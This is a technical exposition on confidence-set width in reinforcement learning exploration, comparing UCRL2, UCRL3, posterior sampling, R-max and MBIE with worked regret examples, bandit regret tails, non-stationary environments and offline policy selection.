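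Extended value iteration finds the best policy over infinitely many models by treating the choice of model as part of the choice of action, which reduces the problem to ordinary planning. In each state, the agent picks an action together with any next-state distribution that the confidence set allows for it. The algorithm starts with a guess at the value of every state and updates it in rounds. In each round, for each action, it shifts as much probability as the width permits to the next state with the highest current value, then adds the highest plausible reward to the expected value of the next state. The highest total among the actions becomes the state's new value.

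For discounted rewards, Strehl and Littman prove that each round shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of $\gamma$. They show that if the bounds are valid, the result is never below the true optimum, because the true distribution is always among the candidates. UCRL2 maximises the average reward per step without discounting, so the agent stops iterating when a round raises the values of all states by nearly the same amount.

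The doubling rule takes far less computation than replanning after every observation. With 12 state-action pairs, the agent plans at most about 230 times in a million steps. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) use real-time dynamic programming to speed up two other optimistic algorithms, with little loss in their guarantees.

### The price of width

Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, set out the standard analysis of such an agent. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy in the true environment, $\tilde V$ the optimistic value of the agent's policy, and $V^\pi$ the value that policy really obtains. The regret of one episode is

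$$V^* - V^\pi = \big(V^* - \tilde V\big) + \big(\tilde V - V^\pi\big).$$

If the bound is valid, $V^* - \tilde V$ is at most zero, so the regret is at most $\tilde V - V^\pi$, the optimistic value minus the value obtained. This difference grows with the width of the bound. In the machine example, after 20 fast steps without a breakage, the optimist values fast running at 10. Fast running is really worth 6.9 and the best policy is worth 8, so the regret is 1.1, the sum of $V^* - \tilde V = -2$ and $\tilde V - V^\pi = 3.1$.

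Suppose the width after $n$ visits is $c/\sqrt n$. The widths over the first $n$ visits to one state-action pair sum to at most $2c\sqrt n$. Over $T$ steps and $SA$ pairs, this bound is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, and comes to $2c\sqrt{SAT}$. The proof converts this total into reward by multiplying it by the range of the optimistic values. In UCRL2's setting that range is at most the diameter $D$, the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. UCRL2's $c$ is proportional to $\sqrt S$, so its regret bound is of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithms. Jaksch and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee less than order $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

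The bound on regret is thus proportional to $c$, and the time until the average loss per step falls to a given level is proportional to $c^2$. In the machine example, running fast is worth more than 8, the value of running slowly, only if the breakage rate is below 2.8 per cent, so an optimistic agent keeps running the machine fast until its bound excludes all such rates. Each fast step loses 0.16, since one fast step followed by slow running is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 8 = 7.84$. The table uses an observed breakage rate equal to the true rate of 5 per cent and a $\delta$ of 0.05, shared among two states and two actions.

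| Bound | Fast steps before the agent gives up | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2's radius | 238,000 | 38,000 |
| Method of mixtures, with $\sigma = 1/2$ | 9,000 | 1,400 |
| Bernstein with peeling | 2,000 | 320 |

All three bounds are valid, so the extra 236,000 fast steps under UCRL2's radius buy no protection that the designer asked for.

### UCRL2 and UCRL3 in experiments

Bourel and colleagues asked whether UCRL2 learns slowly because it explores optimistically or because its confidence bounds are too wide. They compared it with their own UCRL3 and two intermediate variants, UCRL2B (which uses empirical Bernstein bounds) and KL-UCRL (which uses the KL divergence). All four ran with $\delta = 0.05$ and the same rule for breaking ties between actions.

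The test environments were RiverSwim chains of 6 and 25 states, two grid worlds of 20 and 55 states, and a randomly generated problem with 100 states and 3 actions. In the grid worlds, the agent starts in one corner, earns a reward only in the opposite corner, and then returns to the start. A move succeeds with probability 0.7; otherwise the agent stays put or slips sideways. The algorithms are not given the grid structure, so they have to estimate about 12,100 unknown quantities in the larger grid world.

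UCRL3 had the lowest regret in every environment. On the 6-state chain, averaged over 50 independent runs, the gap is large enough that the plot needs a logarithmic scale. Bourel and colleagues describe the initial phase, before the agent begins to learn, as an order of magnitude shorter than UCRL2's. They don't list the durations, so the factor of ten is a rough summary.

While UCRL2's confidence radius is above 2, it rules out no transition probabilities, so the optimistic planner assumes that any action can lead to the best state with certainty. During this phase, the agent's observations of where its actions lead have no effect on its plan. With 6 states, 2 actions and evenly spread visits, the phase lasts about 3,100 steps. With 100 states and 3 actions, it lasts about two million.

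In addition to measuring regret, Bourel and colleagues calculate and compare the leading terms of the theoretical regret bounds for RiverSwim, divided by $\sqrt{T\ln(T/\delta)}$ and without constant factors.

| States | UCRL2 | UCRL2B (for $T = 100$) | UCRL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 124.9 | 38.6 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 1,736 | 148.5 | 94.9 |
| 100 | 46,394 | 775.3 | 408 |

The ratio between UCRL2 and UCRL3 grows from about 4 to over 100, because UCRL3's leading term depends on how many next states each action really has and how far apart those states are. The figures are useful for comparing how the algorithms scale, but they don't predict regret. UCRL3's full bound has another term, $60DKS^{2/3}A^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, where $K$ is the largest number of possible next states. On the 6-state chain, this term alone exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 1.6 million steps.

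UCRL3 also changes the planner, so narrower bounds were not the only cause of the improvement. For each state-action pair, the new planner starts with the next states the agent has observed and the state with the highest value. It then adds unobserved states in order of value until the remaining states could add little to the optimistic value. UCRL3 beat even UCRL2B, which already used Bernstein bounds. When all $n$ observations of a pair lead to the same next state, the code that Bourel and colleagues ran replaces the proved lower limit on that state's probability with $(1/2)^n$, for which they give no proof.

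### Rectangular confidence sets

Extended value iteration takes little computation because the agent can choose the most favourable transition distribution at each state-action pair independently. A confidence set that permits this is called rectangular. Osband and Van Roy argue that rectangular sets are too optimistic even if the bound at each pair is as narrow as it can validly be.

The simplest example has only one action. Each episode starts in state 0 and moves to one of $2N$ next states with equal probability. Half of these states always give a reward of 1 and the rest always give 0, so the expected reward per episode is 0.5. An agent that averaged its rewards over 1,000 episodes would estimate this value to within a few hundredths, regardless of the number of states.

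Suppose there are 100 next states and the agent knows the transition probabilities, but estimates each state's reward separately from about 10 observations. If it allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1, each reward estimate has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. An optimist that raises every reward by one standard error raises its value for the episode by 0.32. But the errors in 100 independent estimates largely cancel, so the standard error of their average is only 0.032. The optimist has overstated the uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. In general, with $S$ next states, the jointly plausible models form something like an ellipse. Bounding each estimate separately gives a rectangle around it, and the optimist picks a corner that is about $\sqrt S$ times too far out.

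Osband and Van Roy simulated 1,000 episodes of this environment for a range of $N$. UCRL2's optimistic values became extremely inaccurate as $N$ grew, even when they gave it the true transition probabilities. The values were also far too high when they gave it the rewards instead, but the $\sqrt S$ in the L1 width is enough to explain that result. KL and Bernstein bounds tighten the L1 width but keep the confidence set rectangular.

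An inflated value does no harm if there is only one action. Osband and Van Roy therefore added a second action, which reaches a rewarding state 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. The optimistic algorithms then had high regret, which rose with the number of next states both when the rewards were unknown and when the transitions were.

The same thing happens across the steps of an episode. An optimistic algorithm assumes the most favorable plausible transition at every step, although errors at different steps also partly cancel.

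A designer could replace the rectangle with an ellipse, but the agent could then no longer optimise each pair separately. Even in the linear bandit, a simpler setting, optimising over an ellipse can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Osband and Van Roy suspected that any optimistic algorithm as efficient with data as their alternative would be impractical to compute. This proved too pessimistic for finite decision processes. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, from the same year, presents an algorithm that adds a bonus for the value error to each reward and then plans as usual. Its regret nearly matches the lower bound for long runs. Worst-case rates are therefore no longer a reason to avoid optimism, although an agent that adds up separate bonuses still overstates its uncertainty in the one-action example.

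### Posterior sampling

As an alternative, Osband and Van Roy recommend posterior sampling, which uses no confidence set. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it with each observation to get a posterior. Before each episode, it draws one model from the posterior, finds the best policy for that model, and follows that policy for the whole episode. The drawn model's random errors at different state-action pairs are independent, so they cancel in the same way as the real errors.

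If the agent starts with a uniform prior over the machine's breakage rate, then after 20 steps without a breakage it draws a rate below 2.8 per cent in about 45 per cent of episodes, and runs the machine fast in those episodes. After 200 fast steps with 10 breakages, it runs the machine fast in only about 3 per cent of episodes. An optimistic agent using UCRL2's radius would still run it fast every time.

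The regret splits as before, with the drawn model replacing the optimistic one. Given the data, the drawn model and the true environment have the same distribution, so the difference between their best values averages to zero, leaving only the estimation error. Osband and Van Roy obtain an expected regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for episodes of $H$ steps, compared with $HS\sqrt{AT}$ in the earlier analysis.

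This is a weaker kind of guarantee than UCRL2's, which holds with high probability in every environment with a finite diameter. The guarantee here is only an average over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so it doesn't cover a particular environment that is unlikely under that prior. The proof also requires a prior in which each pair's transition probabilities are independent of the other pairs' and follow a Dirichlet distribution (a standard family of distributions over probabilities).

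Osband and Van Roy compared posterior sampling with UCRL2 on chains of up to 100 states, in which only a policy of always moving right earns a reward on average. Posterior sampling found the best policy in every run, although such chains are far from typical of the uniform prior they gave the agent. It was many orders of magnitude faster than UCRL2 even on fairly short chains. Its learning time grew roughly as the cube of the chain's length, while UCRL2's grew as the fifth power.

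They also tried shrinking the optimistic algorithms' confidence sets, to as little as one hundredth of the original width. This sometimes helped, but it did not change how learning time grew with the chain's length, and with the narrowest sets some runs could fail to converge.

UCRL2 is a weak baseline because its radius is so wide. Bourel and colleagues compared UCRL3 with a version of posterior sampling adapted to average rewards, and the results were mixed. Posterior sampling did well on the 6-state RiverSwim chain and especially well in both grid worlds, but it fell behind UCRL3 on longer chains. On the random 100-state problem it was competitive at first but later fell behind, and it did very badly on a 10-state problem in which most actions gave high rewards. Much of the advantage that Osband and Van Roy measured for posterior sampling may therefore come from UCRL2's loose bounds. Which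 of the two principles works better seems to depend on the environment, and perhaps on how well the prior suits it.

### Visit thresholds and exploration bonuses

R-max, an algorithm from 2002, replaces the gradually shrinking width with a threshold of $m$ visits. The agent treats every state-action pair below the threshold as if it gave the maximum reward. Once a pair reaches $m$ visits, the agent treats its estimates as exact. In effect, the width is unlimited up to $m$ visits and zero afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) lists R-max among the algorithms that learn near-optimal behaviour from a polynomial number of samples.

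A polynomial can still be enormous. Strehl and Littman call a pair "known" when it has enough visits for a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, and their proof needs

$$m \ge \frac{8\big[\ln(2^S-2) + \ln(2SAm/\delta)\big]}{\tau^2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{6}.$$

For 6 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 1$, with values from 0 to 10, this comes to about 82 million visits per state-action pair. Anyone who uses R-max in practice has to choose a much smaller $m$ and give up the guarantee.

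Strehl and Littman's own algorithm, model-based interval estimation (MBIE), uses Weissman's width and optimistic planning much as UCRL2 does. Its worst-case guarantee is slightly weaker than R-max's, but it can save many trials. In a problem with a single state, R-max tries every action $m$ times, while MBIE drops an action as soon as its upper limit falls below that of a better one. A simpler variant, MBIE-EB, plans with the estimated model and adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt n$ to each reward, where

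$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAm/\delta)}{2}}.$$

In the same example, with $m = 1000$, $\beta$ is about 26. After 100 visits the bonus is still 2.6 per step, although no reward exceeds 1.

The practical results of these algorithms depend a good deal on settings that don't come from the theory. In MBIE, $m$ only limits how many observations of each state-action pair the agent uses. Strehl and Littman report that a very large or infinite limit worked better in their experiments than a finite one, which they had imposed mainly for the proof. Rao and Whiteson, who propose an alternative called V-MAX, write that MBIE needs careful parameter tuning and that R-max performs poorly because its early exploration in each state is random. Results for MBIE with tuned constants therefore support the form of the bonus but provide little evidence about the width that a given $\delta$ requires.

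A more recent comparison comes from Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*. Their algorithm gives the estimated reward less weight while the agent is uncertain and puts a measure of the uncertainty in its place, where MBIE-EB adds a bonus to a reward estimate that may itself be unreliable. The number of steps on which the agent may fall short by more than $\epsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{S^2A}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2},$$

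where Strehl and Littman's bound was of order $S^2A/\big(\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6\big)$. For the example above, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the figure falls from 72 million to about 19,000. The proof gets by with "quasi-optimism", a weaker requirement under which the agent's value may fall slightly below the true optimum.

Ma and Lee tested the methods on two small standard problems, the highly random Chain and the deterministic Loop. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 steps.

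| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| R-max | 3,090 | 394 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| MBIE-EB | 3,462 | not given |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

On Chain, MBIE-EB, a simple bonus from 2008, scored about 300 higher than posterior sampling, and its score differed from EUBRL's by less than EUBRL's standard error of 16. R-max did well on Loop, where one visit to a state-action pair reveals everything about it, and badly on Chain, where learning about a pair takes many visits. Posterior sampling fell behind again on larger versions of DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must make a long run of correct moves to find the reward. Ma and Lee think posterior sampling probably draws new models too often, which makes the agent keep exploring when it has nearly found the best policy.

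## Exploring with a bound that is too narrow

If the bound is too narrow, an exploring agent can drop a good action after a few unlucky results, and its estimate then stays wrong because it collects no new data on that action. Overestimates don't persist this way, because the agent keeps taking the overrated action and the new outcomes bring the estimate down. In the regret decomposition for optimistic agents, a valid bound keeps $V^* - \tilde V$, the optimal value minus the agent's optimistic estimate, at or below zero. A bound that is too narrow can make this difference positive, and visits to other actions don't reduce it.

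### Abandoning a good action

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent knows this. Action B leads with probability 0.6 to a state with reward 1, and otherwise to one with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know the probability. B is better by 0.1 per step on average. The agent starts by trying B three times. With probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$, all three tries fail, and its estimate for B is then zero.

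The optimistic value of B now equals the width at $n = 3$, where width means the limit on the error in this one probability. If the width is below 0.5, the agent takes A. The outcome of A carries no information about B, so if the width depends only on the visit count, the agent never tries B again. It loses 0.1 per step in 6.4 per cent of runs, so its expected regret grows by at least 0.0064 per step. Other unlucky sequences, such as one success followed by several failures, add to this. A width below 0.5 is too narrow for a $\delta$ of 5 per cent, because the bound would exclude the true probability of 0.6 in the 6.4 per cent of runs where the first three tries fail.

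Many algorithms use a width that also grows slowly with time, such as $c\sqrt{\ln t/n}$ at step $t$, so that the agent eventually returns to every action. After $k$ failures and no successes, it returns to B once $c\sqrt{\ln t/k}$ exceeds 0.5, which happens at step

$$t = e^{k/(4c^2)}.$$

For $c = 1$ and three failures, the agent is due to retry B at about step 2. It has already passed that step, so it tries B again at once. For smaller $c$, the wait is much longer.

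| $c$ | Step at which the agent retries B after three failures | Reward lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at once | none |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 4,200 | 420 |
| 0.2 | 140 million | 14 million |

Reducing $c$ from 0.3 to 0.2 multiplies the wait by about 33,000, because the wait grows exponentially with $1/c^2$. A fourth failure at $c = 0.2$ would postpone the next try to step 72 billion.

Each further failure has a probability of 0.4 and multiplies the wait by $e^{1/(4c^2)}$, which is 1.3 for $c = 1$ and 518 for $c = 0.2$. When $c$ is below about 0.52, 0.4 times this factor is more than 1, so the longest runs of failures contribute the most to the expected loss even though they are the rarest. Above that value, longer runs contribute less and less.

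By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that B's average falls below its true mean by more than the bonus is at most $t^{-2c^2}$. At step 1,000, this bound is one in a million for $c = 1$ and 58 per cent for $c = 0.2$, so the smaller bonus provides almost no guarantee.

The wider bonus loses more than the narrower one if B is the worse action. Suppose B succeeds with probability 0.4. The agent then keeps trying it until the bonus falls to 0.1, which takes about $100\,c^2\ln t$ tries. Over 140 million steps, that means about 1,900 tries and a loss of about 190 for $c = 1$, and about 75 tries and a loss of about 7.5 for $c = 0.2$. So the wider bonus loses about 180 more when B is bad, while the narrower one loses 890,000 on average when B is good, from the three initial failures alone.

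### The distribution of regret in bandits

The example is close to a bandit problem, which has one state and an agent that repeatedly picks an action and receives a random reward. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that the same kind of failure is unavoidable for algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret.

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that an algorithm that performs reasonably in every environment of a given class must take an inferior action with mean reward $\mu_i$ at least about $\ln T/d(\mu_i, \mu^*)$ times on average over $T$ steps. Here $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best action, and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distributions with these two means. Fan and Glynn call an algorithm "optimized" if it attains this lower bound. One example is KL-UCB, which picks the action with the highest upper limit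 under a KL bound.

For normally distributed rewards and most other continuous ones, they prove that the regret $R(T)$ of any optimized algorithm satisfies

$$\Pr\big(R(T) > x\big) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for $x$ from any small power of $T$ up to a fixed fraction of $T$. The sign $\approx$ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio close to 1 when $T$ is large. The expected regret grows only as $\ln T$, but the expected square of the regret grows almost as fast as $T$. Ignoring constants, the average regret after a million steps is of order 14 and its standard deviation of order 1,000.

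The proof makes precise what happened to action B. Let the best action have mean $\mu_1$ and the second-best $\mu_2$, and suppose the early rewards of the best action average $z$, which is below $\mu_2$. The algorithm then treats the best action as an inferior one and takes it only about $\ln T/d(z,\mu_2)$ times in $T$ steps. The chance that an action with mean $\mu_1$ averages $z$ over $n$ tries is about $e^{-n\,d(z,\mu_1)}$. Substituting the number of tries for $n$ gives a probability of about

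$$T^{-d(z,\mu_1)/d(z,\mu_2)}.$$

A large loss is most likely to come from the $z$ that makes this exponent closest to zero. For normal rewards, the ratio of divergences is $(\mu_1-z)^2/(\mu_2-z)^2$, which approaches 1 as $z$ becomes very low, giving the $1/x$ law. If rewards are 0 or 1, $z$ cannot go below zero, so the tail is somewhat lighter. For success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the lowest ratio is $\ln 0.4/\ln 0.5$, about 1.32, so the probability of regret above $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-1.32}$.

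Overestimating the second-best action is almost never the cause of a loss proportional to $T$. That action would have to give unusually high rewards a number of times proportional to $T$, and the probability of this falls exponentially with $T$. The best action needs to give low rewards only about $\ln T$ times to cause the same loss. Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with large regret, the estimates for the inferior actions are close to their true values.

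### Misspecification and the price of protection

The regret tail of an optimized algorithm is already as heavy as its guarantee allows, since any tail heavier than $1/x$ would make expected regret grow faster than $\ln T$. A small error in the algorithm's assumptions is therefore enough to break the guarantee. Suppose KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, but the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. With two actions, the tail exponent changes from $-1$ to $-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$. If the true variance is larger than assumed, expected regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{1-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$. The same is true of Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling, so avoiding confidence sets does not remove the problem.

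In the example with actions A and B, $c = 0.2$ gives roughly the bonus that KL-UCB would use for normal rewards with a variance of 0.02. The true variance of B's reward is 0.24, twelve times as large.

Dependence between successive rewards has a similar effect. If the rewards from each action follow a first-order autoregressive model with correlation $\beta$ between successive rewards, the tail exponent is at least $-(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, even if the algorithm uses the correct variance. An agent could see such rewards if its description of the state left out something that persists between steps, such as wear on a machine.

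As a remedy, Fan and Glynn divide the divergence in KL-UCB by $1+b$ for some $b > 0$. The agent then takes the action with the highest $z$ that satisfies

$$\frac{d(\hat\mu, z)}{1+b} \le \frac{\ln(1+t\ln^2 t)}{n},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the action's average reward so far. When the model's assumptions hold, this gives

$$\Pr\big(R(T)>x\big) \lesssim x^{-(1+b)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R(T)] \approx (1+b)\,\ln T\sum_i \frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{d(\mu_i,\mu^*)},$$

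where $\lesssim$ compares logarithms in the same way as before, and the sum runs over the inferior actions. The agent pays for a lighter tail with a proportionally higher expected regret. Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can get this tail in every environment for less.

For normal rewards, the width of the bound is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1+b)\ln(1+t\ln^2 t)}{n}},$$

so it grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{1+b}$. A bound that is 41 per cent wider doubles the expected regret and changes the tail from $1/x$ to $1/x^2$. On this rough scale, a loss above 1,000 goes from a chance of one in a thousand to one in a million. The wider bound also keeps the expected regret logarithmic for true variances up to $(1+b)\sigma^2$.

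| True rewards, compared with what the algorithm assumes | $b$ | Tail exponent | Growth of expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0 | −1 | $\ln T$ |
| Variance 1.5 times as large | 0 | −0.67 | at least about $T^{0.33}$ |
| Variance twice as large | 0 | −0.5 | at least about $T^{0.5}$ |
| Correlation of 0.5 between successive rewards | 0 | −0.33 or heavier | at least about $T^{0.67}$ |
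| As assumed | 1 | −2 | $2\ln T$ |
| Variance twice as large | 1 | −1 | at most about $2\ln T$ |

The theorems concern very large $T$, but Fan and Glynn's simulations show the predicted exponents within several thousand steps. For correlated normal rewards, they could not prove that a larger bonus helps, but in simulations with correlations $\beta$ up to 0.45, multiplying the exploration term by $1.1(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ restored an exponent of about −1.1. At $\beta = 0.45$ this factor is 2.9, which makes the bound 1.7 times as wide because the width scales with the factor's square root.

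### From one state to many

A bandit is a one-state decision process, so the heavy tail carries over to any reinforcement learning algorithm that is optimized in Fan and Glynn's sense on one-state problems. Their exact exponents don't carry over, because the proof depends on how often the algorithm tries each action in a bandit.

*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives upper limits on the probability of large regret in tabular problems, using a model-based algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to each reward. Once regret exceeds a scale that depends on the environment, the limit falls as fast as the tail of a normal distribution up to some threshold, then more slowly, exponentially in a power of the regret. A tuning parameter $\alpha$ trades expected regret against the range over which the faster decline holds. Because these limits apply to algorithms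 with suitable bonuses, they show that a designer can avoid heavy tails, but not how heavy the tail becomes if the bonus is too small.

A narrow bound also has more places to fail when there are many states. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) requires a bonus-based agent's value functions to be optimistic with high probability, and each state's value to nearly agree with the values of the states that follow it. An underestimate at a late state therefore lowers the value of every path that leads there. Suppose a reward lies at the end of a ten-state path, and at each state there is an independent 6.4 per cent chance that early failures make the agent abandon the right action. The agent then fails to learn the path in 48 per cent of runs.

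### Environments that change

A bound can also become too narrow because the environment changes while the agent collects data. The usual remedy is to estimate the transition probabilities from only the last $W$ steps. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) shows that this can fail badly even if the environment changes only three times within the window.

The example has two states, with actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state 1 and $b_1$ and $b_2$ in state 2. In one version of the environment, $a_1$ and $b_1$ keep the agent where it is, while $a_2$ and $b_2$ move it to the other state. The other version swaps these effects. Transitions are deterministic, so in either version the agent can reach the other state in one step. The window consists of four periods of $\tau = W/4$ steps each, and the environment switches versions at the end of each period. The agent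 starts in state 1.

1. In the first period the agent takes $a_1$, which keeps it in state 1.
2. At the start of the second period $a_1$ moves it to state 2. There it takes $b_2$, which now keeps it in place.
3. In the third period the agent has changed its policy and takes $b_1$, which again keeps it in place.
4. At the start of the fourth period $b_1$ moves it back to state 1. There it takes $a_2$, which now keeps it in place.

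The agent has taken each action about $\tau$ times. Actions $a_1$ and $b_1$ have each crossed once in $\tau+1$ tries, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ have never crossed. The agent's transition model therefore estimates that crossing takes $\tau+1$ steps on average, although it has never taken more than one.

The confidence set helps little because it narrows as visits accumulate. It allows a crossing probability of at most order $\sqrt{\ln W/W}$, so crossing takes on the order of $\sqrt{W/\ln W}$ steps even under the most favourable model in the set. The table uses the L1 radius from the 2020 version of the work, $2\sqrt{2S\ln(SAT/\delta)/n}$, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $T = W$.

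| Window $W$ | True steps to cross | Steps in the estimated model | Steps in the most favourable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 4.4 |
| 400,000 | 1 | 100,001 | 38 |
| 40 million | 1 | 10,000,001 | 340 |

The radius covers the sampling error around the average of the transition probabilities that applied when the agent took each action. But the agent tried different actions at different times, so this average resembles neither version of the environment. The problem doesn't arise in changing bandits, because they have only one state and the agent has no other state to reach. Forgetting old data is enough there to achieve the best possible regret rate.

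The regret guarantee for optimistic agents multiplies the width of the set by the crossing time of a model in the set, so it becomes weak when every model in the set has a long crossing time. Cheung and colleagues prove that every model in the narrow set has a long crossing time and conclude that high regret may follow. They do not prove that an agent using the narrow set must have high regret.

### Widening on purpose

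Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, repair the set by adding a constant $\eta$ to its radius. A transition model stays in the set if its L1 distance from the estimate is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(SAT/\delta)}{n}} + \eta.$$

An optimistic planner can now move a probability of $\eta/2$ to any next state, no matter how many visits accumulate. Under some model in the set, getting from any state to any other therefore takes at most $2/\eta$ steps on average.

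The proof improves on this by considering two cases each time the agent replans. If the current transition probabilities lie in the widened set, the set contains a model with the true crossing time, and the usual analysis works. If they lie outside it, they must have changed considerably relative to $\eta$ within the window. Let $B_p$ be the sum, over all steps in the run, of the largest L1 change in transition probabilities at any state-action pair. Because the total change is at most $B_p$, the second case can affect only on the order of $B_pW/\eta$ steps.

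The cost of widening is a term of order $D_{\max}T\eta$, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest diameter the environment ever has. It arises because the planner may now be too optimistic by up to about $D_{\max}\eta$ at every step. A small $\eta$ makes this term small but increases $B_pW/\eta$. Cheung and colleagues balance the two with

$$W = \frac{3\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}T^{1/2}}{\sqrt{B_r+B_p+1}}, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{(B_p+1)W}{T}},$$

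where $B_r$ measures the total change in rewards. For two states, two actions, a million steps, fixed rewards and three complete swaps, $B_p$ is 6. The window is then about 2,500 steps and $\eta$ about 0.13. With the visits spread evenly over the four pairs, the ordinary radius is 0.68, so widening adds about a fifth.

Regret here means the reward lost compared with the best average reward of the environment in force at each step. The guarantee over $T$ steps is of order $T^{3/4}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ in a fixed environment. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) cites a lower limit of order $T^{2/3}$ for any algorithm. For a million steps, ignoring all other factors, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000.

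The formulas for $W$ and $\eta$ require the designer to know how much the environment will change. Cheung and colleagues give another algorithm for when this is unknown. It divides the run into blocks and uses a bandit algorithm to choose a combination of $W$ and $\eta$ for each block, based on the rewards earned in earlier blocks. Its guarantee is of the same order as the guarantee for a known amount of change.

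Widening is unnecessary if, for every pair of states, there is a single action that always moves the agent from one to the other with at least a fixed probability. The narrow set then always contains a model with a short crossing time, and the guarantee improves to order $T^{2/3}$. Cheung and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock, where every level of demand always has some minimum probability. The two-state example fails the condition because the action that moves the agent between the states keeps changing.

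They also compared their two algorithms with UCRL2, and with a version of UCRL2 that restarts at regular intervals, on a changing problem with two states and 5,000 steps. Their algorithms collected at least 20 per cent more reward in all but one setting, where the gain was 12 per cent. They credit the widening, but the experiment doesn't show that widening helped, so the case for it rests on their proof. No competitor used a sliding window without widening, so the gain may have come from the window. By their own theorem, the problem also doesn't require widening, because one action always crosses between the states with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

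### Shrinking theoretical widths in practice

Designers often multiply a theoretical width by a small constant because the agent then learns faster in tests. This is reasonable when the formula gives a wider bound than necessary. In the earlier example with 100 visits, UCRL2's radius divided by six is still wider than the time-uniform bound, so the confidence set remains valid. Dividing the radius by 100, the most extreme reduction Osband and Van Roy tried, leaves a width of 0.03. With six equally likely next states, the average L1 error after 100 visits is about 0.18, so the set would almost always miss the true model.

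A short run can also justify a bound that is too narrow. Over 1,000 steps with actions A and B, an agent with $c = 1$ loses about 69 if B succeeds with probability 0.4. An agent with $c = 0.2$ loses at most about 100 if B is good and it abandons B from the start, so it would have to do this in more than two thirds of runs to lose as much on average as the first agent. The three initial failures that cause the worst delays occur in only 6.4 per cent of runs. Over 140 million steps, however, the agent with $c = 0.2$ loses several thousand times as much on average as the agent with $c = 1$.

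A designer cannot reliably judge from a few dozen test runs how far to shrink the width. If a narrow bound makes the agent abandon the best action in one run in a thousand, there is a 95 per cent chance that 50 test runs will include no such case. The designer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Choosing the constant with the lowest average regret in a small test therefore favours widths whose failures are too rare to appear in it. Fan and Glynn's results suggest that choosing by average regret is risky even with unlimited test runs, because minimising it produces a heavy tail of high-regret runs and leaves no margin for wrong assumptions.

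It is safer to replace a loose inequality with a tighter one first, and to shrink the width below the valid bound only if the run is short or an occasional very poor run is acceptable. In a changing environment, no fixed multiple of the usual formula is enough, because the formula goes to zero as visits accumulate but the error from outdated data does not. The designer has to add a constant to the width or limit how much data the agent pools.

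## Choosing a policy from a fixed dataset

A hospital or an online shop that has only records of past decisions must use them to choose a policy, and may have to keep that policy for years. Unlike an exploring agent, it cannot correct its estimates by trying actions.

### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Suppose ten policies are all worth 0.5, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 0.65. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate therefore overestimates its value by 0.15 on average. With 100 policies, the gap is 0.25. A problem with 25 states and 4 actions has about $10^{15}$ deterministic policies, although many of their estimates share the same errors.

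Actions with little data have the largest errors, so they contribute most to this effect. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) shows the consequences in a small grid world. The policy that collected the data took some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained some state-action pairs only once or twice. An agent that planned on the estimated model fairly often learned a disastrous policy, because it relied on transitions that had occurred by luck. Its average performance did not rise steadily with the size of the dataset, but this irregularity disappeared when the data were collected with uniformly random actions.

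### Penalties and robust MDPs

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from each reward. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, make the penalty proportional to $e(s,a)$, the width of the L1 bound at that state-action pair. For rewards between 0 and 1, it can be

$$b(s,a) = \frac{\gamma\, e(s,a)}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

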